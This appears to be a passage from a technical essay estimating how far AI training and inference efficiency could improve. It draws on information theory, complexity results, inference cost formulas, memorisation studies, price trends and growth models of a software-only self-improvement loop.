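The average penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true odds, but even then it is 0.469 bits, which is the coin's entropy. The same holds for any source of data, including text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that the process that generates the data is a perfect model of itself, and that no model can predict the data better on average.

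A language model's loss is the same kind of penalty, measured with natural logarithms. The constants in the scaling curves in earlier sections, 1.69 for DeepMind's text and 1.9 for Gundlach and colleagues', are estimates of the text's entropy, or irreducible loss. A loss of 1.69 per token is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

Unlike the theorem, these constants are not exact. Each is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, and the curve for a better kind of model might flatten out lower.

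The entropy of text limits how well a model can predict text, but it is a poor guide to how capable the model can become. Models already seem close to that limit. DeepMind's formula gives its Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 was avoidable. A tiny change in loss can still go with a large change in ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 decides whether a proof works, and that a model gives the right one a probability of 50%. If the model learned to get that token right every time, its average loss would fall by only 0.00007.

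### Bits per example

The answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of possibilities, so picking out one possibility from 2ᴷ takes K bits of information. If each example supplies at most b useful bits, a learner needs at least K/b examples, whatever algorithm it uses.

To apply the bound to AI, we have to guess both numbers. Suppose a broadly expert system must take in 10¹¹ bits that it can't work out for itself. At ten bits per word, that would fill 100,000 books of 100,000 words each, with nothing repeated. For comparison, today's leading models learn from around 20 trillion tokens.

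| Useful bits per token | Tokens needed | Share of 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10¹³ | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 10¹² | 1/20 |
| 1 | 10¹¹ | 1/200 |

The avoidable part of the loss roughly indicates which row applies, since it measures what a model could still learn to predict. For Chinchilla it is 0.25 in natural logarithms, or 0.36 bits per token, which falls between the last two rows. On these assumptions, better software could reduce the data by a factor of between 20 and 200. But the assumed 10¹¹ bits may be far too many. The 100 million words a child hears contain only about 10⁹ bits, and if general competence needs no more than that, the minimum amount of data falls by a factor of 100.

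The bound barely limits how far training compute could fall. A learner has to read its data at least once, but reading 10¹² tokens at one operation each takes only 10¹² FLOP. OpenAI is thought to have used about 10¹⁵ times as much to train GPT-6 Astra.

### Getting more from computation

The bound also covers only what a learner can't work out for itself. The rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero became better than any human with no other information about the game. By the usual measures of information, its practice games added almost nothing to the rules and the training program, but the finished network was large and had clearly learned something.

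Finzi and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the usual measures assume unlimited computing power. An observer with that much power could deduce perfect play from the rules and would have nothing to learn from practice. For an observer with limited computing power, they divide the information in data into epiplexity, which is the structure the observer can extract and store in a model, and time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to it.

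A training run gives a rough measure of both the randomness and the structure in data. Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over a billion tokens. The loss then adds up to 3 billion bits. The final loss of 2 bits per token, multiplied by a billion tokens, gives 2 billion bits that count as apparently random. The remaining 1 billion count as structure the model has absorbed. A file of random passwords would have plenty of entropy but almost no structure, while a program's inner workings would have a lot of structure.

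Computation can create structure in this sense. In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule turns each square of a grid on or off according to its neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rule, but a limited one may do better to learn how gliders move, which is not part of the rule. A software-only loop might similarly replace some missing data with computation.

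A learner can also miss structure because it has too little computing power. Cryptographers use programs that expand a short random key, say 256 bits, into a million bits that look random. The output has at most 256 bits of entropy, but a learner that can't break the program will do no better than guess, so its floor is nearly 4,000 times the entropy. Much of cryptography assumes that such programs are unbreakable, but nobody has proved it.

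Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner finds, but Finzi and colleagues note that this structure isn't guaranteed to help with any particular task. We therefore can't use epiplexity to work out how far capability could rise.

### How fast errors can fall

Statisticians have worked out how quickly the best possible method can reduce its error as the number of examples grows. They usually consider a whole class of problems and judge each method by its error on the problem where it does worst. The fastest rate at which any method can reduce this worst-case error is called the minimax rate.

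One standard result covers smooth relationships between d inputs and an output. With n noisy examples, the average squared error can fall no faster than

n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where s measures smoothness. The table takes s = 2.

| Inputs | Extra data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 times |
| 10 | 3,200 times |
| 100 | 10²⁶ times |

With 100 inputs, each tenfold reduction in error would take 10²⁶ times more data, even for a method that needs only a tenth as many examples as another at every level of error. If only two of those inputs matter and a learner can discover which two, that factor falls to about 32. Finding structure can therefore save far more data than reducing an existing method's data needs by a constant factor.

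Text has a lot of structure. According to DeepMind's formula, a tenfold cut in the part of the loss that comes from too little data takes about 3,700 times more data. That is close to the figure in the row for ten inputs, even though a language model uses thousands of words to predict the next one. This suggests that transformers already use much of the structure in text, though the comparison is loose because the loss isn't a squared error.

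Minimax rates are the weakest of these limits in practice because they apply only to a stated class of problems. A learner that exploits extra structure is working on an easier class. Nobody knows what structure remains to be found in text or the other data that AI learns from.

### Five bits out of a thousand

A small puzzle shows how far a problem's data and compute requirements can differ. The task is to find which five bits a hidden rule uses, given random 1,000-bit strings and the label the rule assigns to each. The label is the parity of those five bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s and 0 otherwise.

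There are about 8.25 × 10¹² ways to choose five bits from 1,000. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so about 43 examples are enough in principle. On average, about one wrong candidate would survive all 43 by luck. Ten more examples reduce the chance that any wrong candidate survives to about one in a thousand.

The obvious way to find the answer is to test all 8.25 trillion candidates. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, is much faster. Suppose there are only three bits, and let a, b and c be 1 if the rule uses the first, second or third bit and 0 if it doesn't. Every example gives an equation in which only odd and even matter:

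- the string 110 has the label 1, so a + b is odd
- the string 011 has the label 1, so b + c is odd
- the string 111 has the label 0, so a + b + c is even

Comparing the first equation with the last gives c = 1. Then b = 0 and a = 1, so the rule uses the first and third bits. With 1,000 bits, the method takes about 10⁹ steps and avoids trillions of tests, but it needs about 1,000 examples, 23 times the minimum.

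A learner with few examples can also do much better than brute force. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) credits the computer scientist Dan Spielman with a method whose running time grows as n^(k/2), for k relevant bits out of n. With five relevant bits, a program splits the search by listing the half million possible pairs of bits, then searching the 166 million possible triples for one that combines with a listed pair to give all the right labels. This takes fewer steps than elimination and needs about a twentieth of the data.

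The split search loses its advantage when the rule uses more bits. With 20 relevant bits out of 1,000, 138 examples are enough in principle, but the split search must check about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten. Elimination still takes 10⁹ steps and 1,000 examples. Collecting about seven times the minimum data would therefore reduce computation by 14 orders of magnitude.

### When one label in ten is wrong

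If one label in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which, each label carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of useful information, where 0.469 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The minimum number of examples for five relevant bits rises from 43 to 81, so the data requirement less than doubles.

But the errors ruin Gaussian elimination. The chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and each time the method combines two equations, it also combines their errors. For low levels of noise, *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) gives a formula for the running time of the best method then known. With 20 relevant bits, the formula gives about 10²⁴ steps, compared with 10⁹ for elimination on clean labels.

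Nobody has found a comparable shortcut since. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) states that every published method for the noisy problem takes time that grows as n^(ck), where c is a constant below 1. It calls finding a much faster method, or proving that none exists, a major unsolved problem.

Cryptographers have relied on the difficulty of learning parities from noisy labels since the early 1990s, according to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026). They believe the problem is hard mostly because attempts to solve it efficiently have failed. Whether its hardness follows from a more basic assumption is still an open question, according to Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues' *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026). Hu's *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (2026) proves that a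 faster algorithm works for a related problem with a wider range of numbers, but its running time still grows almost exponentially.

A new algorithm can therefore cut computation by many orders of magnitude on the same hardware for some problems, while for others there may be no such algorithm. The clean and noisy puzzles look almost identical, so a researcher who knew only brute force would have little reason to expect them to differ this much. Parity is an extreme case, because a learner that has found four of the five bits still predicts no better than chance. On many real tasks, partial progress improves performance, which is one reason neural networks can learn them.

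### Why nobody can prove a compute floor

Proving that general capability needs a minimum amount of compute would require a mathematical definition of general capability. Nobody has a definition that covers tasks as different as running a company, writing a proof and comforting a friend.

Few strong limits have been proved, even for precisely defined problems. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains that the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright, so researchers rely on assumptions such as P ≠ NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems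 with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly.

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that the hardest cases of some problems become impractical to solve as they grow. It would not set a minimum on the computation AI needs, because an AI system usually needs a good enough answer to an ordinary case, and existing programs already find such answers for many problems in NP.

### What the results of 2026 change

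Fortnow thought in 2016 that nobody was likely to disprove the field's stronger assumptions soon. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude found the core of a faster algorithm without human input, using 14 million tokens of output.

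Many other limits depended on the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the example of finding k points in a network that are all linked to one another. If the hypothesis were true, the obvious method would be essentially the best possible. That limit may still hold, but it no longer has a proof.

The discovery saves no compute in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use.

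A result about matrix multiplication is more relevant, because neural networks spend most of their compute on it. The usual method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. In October, OpenAI lowered the best known exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November the company released a paper showing that the exponent can't go any lower.

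According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), any procedure that multiplies two n × n matrices using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, the usual method takes 10¹² multiplications and the lower bound is 5 × 10⁸, so a better method could reduce the count by at most a factor of 2,000.

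This is a true lower limit on compute, but only for one operation, and it doesn't cover procedures that manipulate individual bits. A neural network also doesn't need exact products of arbitrary tables. A developer could use approximate products, tables with many zeros or a learning method that needs fewer multiplications.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table of numbers, a quantity similar to the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the table's width. The proved minimum still grows slowly. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's version as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω hides an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, a table 1,000 numbers wide needs at least about 500,000 operations,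 while the best known method needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that P ≠ NP was still an open question on 3 December.

### How other algorithms have improved

Since no theorem gives a minimum amount of compute for AI, the history of other algorithms offers a rough comparison. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves a single problem exactly. Nearly half had hardly improved since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because polynomial-time algorithms had replaced exponential-time ones.

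| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The gains depend on input size because a better algorithm usually slows the growth in the number of steps as the input gets larger. For example, researchers found faster ways to find the run of adjacent numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. They reduced the time from order n³ to order n, a trillionfold gain for a list of a million numbers. Hardware improved about 30,000-fold over the same period, according to a comparison quoted by the Computing Community Consortium (2024).

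Sherry and Thompson don't know why so many families stalled. Some problems may have attracted little interest, some may be intractable, and some algorithms were already the best possible. Sorting by comparisons has a proven limit. A million items can be in 1,000,000! different orders, and comparing two items gives at most one bit of information, so sorting them takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million. Bubble sort, a simpler method in the same family, can need 500 billion.

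But the floor for sorting applies only to methods that compare items. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, a program can count how often each number occurs and write them out in order. This takes about four steps per item, or 4 million in all, by Sherry and Thompson's count. AI researchers could likewise escape a limit on one kind of method by finding a different kind.

The last possible improvement to an algorithm is sometimes tiny. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm that finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson says that whether this could be done had been a huge open problem for decades. No algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor, because it has to read the whole network. But the previous best method was slower by a factor of at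 most about 4 for any network that could exist.

We can't use this history to estimate the odds for AI, because Sherry and Thompson studied exact solutions to textbook problems, while a neural network learns approximate solutions to tasks that nobody has fully defined. But the history does show that a long period of slow progress is poor evidence of a limit. Between 1990 and August 2026, researchers reduced the exponent for matrix multiplication only from 2.376 to 2.371, but by October 2026 it had fallen to 2.25.

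## How cheaply a capable model can be run

The chip time needed to run a model determines how many automated researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. For a model of known size, a few facts about the chip are enough to calculate that time.

### What one token costs

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies every active parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two FLOP per active parameter. It also has to fetch those parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, combines the two in a simple formula:

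chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and 2N / C

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes each takes, and b is the number of requests the chip serves at once. Each second, the chip reads B bytes and performs C FLOP.

Suppose a model has 10¹¹ parameters, all active, and writes 50 tokens a second for one user. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second. At one byte per parameter, the chips must also read 100 gigabytes 50 times a second, or 5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, but it reads only 3.3 terabytes a second and holds 80 gigabytes. The model therefore needs two H100s, which spend most of their time reading memory and use only 0.25% of their arithmetic capacity.

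Batching avoids most of this waste by reading each parameter once and applying it to many users' requests. With 300 users, the two H100s still read 5 terabytes a second, but they do 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, three-quarters of their maximum. Beyond about 300 requests, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so a larger batch makes every user wait longer without making tokens cheaper. Batching cannot reduce the two FLOP per active parameter that each token requires.

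### Why this is not a hundred times better than a brain

The example model uses 10¹³ FLOP per second, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. But plausible estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the brain could use anywhere from the same amount of computation as the model to 10,000 times as much. The brain's figure also includes seeing, moving and learning, while the model's covers only writing text.

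More importantly, tokens per second don't measure how much work gets done. In an eight-hour day, a brain performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the central estimate, enough for the example model to write 144 million tokens. The model is far more efficient than the person if it can do the same day's work in a million tokens, but less efficient if it needs a billion. Using little compute per token doesn't help if the model can't do the work at all.

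### Savings on the same chips

Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the data a chip must read from memory, and many chips also do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. Erdil calculated the effect for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on H100s rented at $2 an hour.

| Bits per parameter | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.70 | 83 |
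| 8 | $0.37 | 99 |
| 4 | $0.23 | 122 |

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how such rounding affects the amount of knowledge a model stores. Each parameter still held about 2 bits of facts after rounding to 8 bits, but only 0.7 after rounding to 4. A 4-bit model with twice as many parameters would therefore take up the same memory as the 8-bit one but store fewer facts. The paper tested only one method of rounding, and a better method may do less damage. But no method can fit 2 bits of information into less than 2 bits of memory, so rounding without losing facts can shrink a model at most eightfold from 16 bits, or fourfold from 8 bits.

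Sparsity reduces the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8% of its parameters per token, and an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. To store the same facts, the sparse model would need 1.3 times as many parameters, but it would do only about a ninth of the ordinary model's arithmetic. The chips must still keep all the parameters in memory, and a large batch makes them read almost all of them, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 16, a batch of 100 tokens leaves a given expert idle only 0.16% of the time. Some parts of the network also process every token. If they make up a tenth of the parameters, sparsity can't cut the arithmetic more than tenfold.

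Distillation produces a model that is smaller overall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that models below some size probably can't be good general agents, however developers train them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so test scores may exaggerate how much a developer can shrink a model without making it worse.

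A model also has to refer back to what it has already read and written. Chips store intermediate results for every earlier token in a cache so they don't have to recompute them at each step. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 36 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it for each new token. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, because every user has a separate cache.

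The cache could be much smaller. At 17 bits per token, the text of the conversation would fit in about 200 kilobytes, so nearly all of the cache's 36 gigabytes is saved computation rather than new information. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 kilobytes of cache per token, a sixth as much as Mistral's model, but its method quadruples the arithmetic for attending to earlier tokens.

Speculative decoding makes each answer arrive sooner. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80%, each pass yields at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens on average, however long the draft. Erdil finds that the method could double the speed of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model at the same cost per token. But the large model still has to process every token, and running the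 small model takes additional computation. If a company's chips were already busy with arithmetic, the method would speed up its automated researchers but wouldn't let it run more of them.

Models can also use fewer tokens for the same job. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the total cost fell by a factor of only about three because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more. This saving has a limit too, because the model must still write out the answer. If the finished program or proof takes up a tenth of the tokens, shorter reasoning can't reduce the total by more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI also notes that harder tasks often inherently need more steps.

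Finally, no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. The 16-bit setup in the table used about 17% of the arithmetic available to it, so better scheduling could increase its throughput by a factor of six at most. Reaching that limit would mean larger batches and slower answers.

Multiplying three of these limits gives a rough total. A developer running an ordinary 16-bit model at 17% utilisation could gain a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic, 6 from keeping the chips fully busy and 9 from sparsity, or about 100. That estimate is generous, because sparse models make high utilisation harder. Developers have also made many of these gains already. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is both sparse and stored in 8 bits. Gains of many orders of magnitude would require much smaller models or far fewer tokens per job.

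### How much a parameter can store

A model that answers without looking facts up needs enough parameters to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, university, employer and other details, so the researchers knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained. Models of many sizes and designs all stored about 2 bits per parameter when they were trained on each fact around 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they were trained on it 100 times.

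In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which a model can only memorise because they contain no patterns. They gave each model more data until the amount it memorised stopped rising, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra memory stored no additional data.

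The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for small transformers that memorised random labels. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 is probably the most useful here, because their models could answer questions with what they had stored. Dividing the size of a body of knowledge, in bits, by the bits stored per parameter gives the smallest model that can hold it. The last column shows the absolute minimum for 8-bit parameters, which can't hold more than 8 bits each.

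| Body of knowledge | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words a child hears by adolescence | 10⁹ | 0.5 billion | 0.28 billion | 0.13 billion |
| English Wikipedia and textbooks | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 billion | 3.9 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Broad expert, as assumed in the previous section | 10¹¹ | 50 billion | 28 billion | 12.5 billion |

The second row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for about 20 billion words of text. In the last row, the earlier example's 100-billion-parameter model could shrink by a factor of two at today's storage density and by a factor of eight at the theoretical limit. Real models will need more space because they learn from messy data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less of the useful part. Putting the name of a reliable source at the start of each useful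 passage reduced the loss to a factor of two.

But a model doesn't have to memorise everything. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. A much smaller model could search the database instead. The data centre's disks are part of the fixed hardware, so a software-only loop could use this method.

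Looking things up also takes compute, because the model must process whatever it finds. A model with 7 billion parameters does 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to read a 1,000-token article. The model with 100 billion parameters could write 70 tokens from memory with the same compute. Searching therefore saves the most compute on facts that the model seldom needs. The model must also have learned enough to search for the right thing, just as a doctor is unlikely to look up a disease they have never heard of.

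None of these experiments measured how many bits it takes to reason well or run a project. A very small model with a good library might be enough if skill takes little space and most of a large model's parameters hold facts, but a library will help much less if skill takes up most of the parameters.

### What prices show

Prices are the best public record of how quickly running costs fall, although they also reflect cheaper chips and changing profit margins. Epoch AI found in its 2025 price data that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. Across six tests and various levels of ability, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900.

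Part of the fall in price comes from smaller models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. In September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 64 and cost $0.08. The number of parameters had fallen 58-fold and the price 750-fold, so cheaper chips, better ways of running models and lower margins must account for the remaining factor of about 13.

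A 2025 paper from Tsinghua University calls the growth in ability per parameter the "densing law". *A price list for 2036* quotes its figures for the price of GPT-3.5-level ability, which fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. At that rate the price halves every 2.6 months, or falls about 24-fold a year.

More recent figures are lower. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

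At $2 an hour, $0.0004 rents an H100 for 0.7 seconds, enough for about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The central estimate is that a brain does that much computation in one second, and a person would need minutes to answer such a question. On this one test, a model may already be hundreds of times more efficient than a person. However, the price may not cover the company's costs, and multiple-choice questions make small models look more capable than they are.

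For a loop on fixed chips, we need to know how much of the fall in cost comes from software. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens each model used on a test and found that the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at models whose parameters anyone can download, since competition should keep the price of running those close to the cost. After allowing for cheaper chips, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. That is much slower than the headline figures, but if it lasted ten years, it would still cut the cost by almost five orders of magnitude.

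The rapid fall in price may not last for any given level of ability. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the price of the highest scores on one science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. We would expect this pattern if older abilities were approaching a minimum cost. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may instead charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. We can't distinguish between these explanations using prices alone.

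Buyers may not be saving much anyway. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, halved in a year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by two-thirds.

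Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a figure for capacity instead of price. It reported in November 2026 that the world's AI chips could run 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier, while their 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain may have come from chips with faster memory, so software probably contributed less than the full 1.8-fold.

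### The physical limit on energy

Physics also sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. When a chip erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost information has to leave the chip as heat. The least energy this can take, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature, which gives the earlier figure of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule.

Davidson and colleagues get their ten erasures per FLOP by assuming 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, which loses 8 bits, and they allow a little more for the steps in between:

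3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule / 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

They estimate that 2025 chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold improvement. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, so most of that improvement would require a different technology.

Reversible computing might go further, because Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. If a circuit adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, nobody can tell which numbers it started with. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5 and run backwards, so it has lost no information. A computer built entirely from such steps could in principle use less energy than the limit allows for ordinary chips.

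All of this improvement would require new chips, so a software-only loop can't achieve any of it. A program can't make a chip reversible if the chip's circuits erase bits at every step.

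## How quickly a self-improving loop would approach its ceiling

Two opposing effects determine how fast a software-only loop would approach its ceiling. Better software provides more and better automated researchers, which speeds up research, but the research uses up the easier improvements, which slows it down. Davidson and Houlden simulated both effects in the paper that put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. With the middle value for every input, the simulated software covers about two-fifths of the distance in the first year and never gets close to the ceiling. That result depends heavily on an arbitrary rule about how progress slows near the ceiling.

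### The growth equation

The model adapts a standard economic theory of innovation. It has three equations:

growth of S per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

- S is the level of software. It doubles with any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.
- L is research labour. AI does all the research, so L rises in proportion to S.
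- C is the compute available for experiments, which stays fixed.
- R is the research input that labour and experiments produce together.
- α is the weight of labour in that input, with a middle value of 0.5.
- λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. At the middle value of 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its middle value is 0.25.
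- a, b, c and d are constants that set the units and the starting speed.

If we put the second and third equations into the first and divide by S, we get the growth rate of software. Since C doesn't change, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β). Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β−λα)

Doublings get shorter if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β, so this happens when r is above 1. They also define p as λα, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. The factor in the last equation is then 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

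An r of 1.2 means that doubling all the research effort so far yields 1.2 doublings of software. In an automated loop, the software also does the research, so the workforce more than doubles and the next round goes faster. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. If that continued forever, all the doublings together would take about 29 times as long as the first, and software would become infinitely good in a finite time, so something must stop the process before then.

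### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then made five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Training gains also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
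| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware, where new methods start to work | 1.7 |
| Research before full automation uses up easy gains | 1.2 |

The adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, and several are guesses. The simulation therefore uses starting values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with nearly a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

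### The straight-line rule

Davidson and Houlden model a ceiling by assuming that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1. That happens after one-sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and after about 72% of them if r starts at 3.6.

The times below use their middle values. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away. They attribute half of recent progress to software, which doubled four times a year, so a year of AI progress equals eight software doublings and the ceiling is 88 doublings away.

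| Share of the distance covered | r | Length of a doubling compared with the one before | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0 |
| One-sixth | 1 | 1 | 5 months |
| One-half | 0.6 | 1.15 | 19 months |
| Seven-tenths | 0.36 | 1.45 | About 20 years |
| Nine-tenths | 0.12 | 4.6 | Hundreds of thousands of years |

Near the end, each doubling takes several times as long as the one before. The loop completes about 35 doublings in its first year and only about 23 more in the next nine years. In practice, somebody would add chips long before the last row mattered.

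The first year's gain is still two-fifths of 11 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25,000 in training efficiency. But the feedback adds little speed in this case. At its fastest, the loop runs only about a third faster than on the first day.

### How much depends on the rule

Davidson and Houlden say their rule "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen much sooner, perhaps because many of the remaining improvements would take huge experiments to find. Or returns might stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

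The second possibility gives a very different outcome. If r stays at 1.2 for the first 80 doublings and falls to zero only over the last eight, the loop reaches the ceiling in under 11 months, with the same starting speed and ceiling as before.

Ord suggests another shape in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by analogy with a population that runs out of room. With A for capability, K for its ceiling and k for a constant,

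growth of A per unit of time = kA − kA²/K

When A is a tenth of the ceiling K, its growth rate is still 90% of what it would be without a limit. An AI could improve by ten orders of magnitude before the limit slowed it noticeably. After that, the remaining gap would shrink by a constant proportion in each period, so the last stretch would be short.

Nobody has watched AI software approach a limit, so no evidence from AI favours one of these shapes over the others. The history of algorithms in general doesn't help much either, since sudden gains like those in matrix multiplication fit none of these smooth curves.

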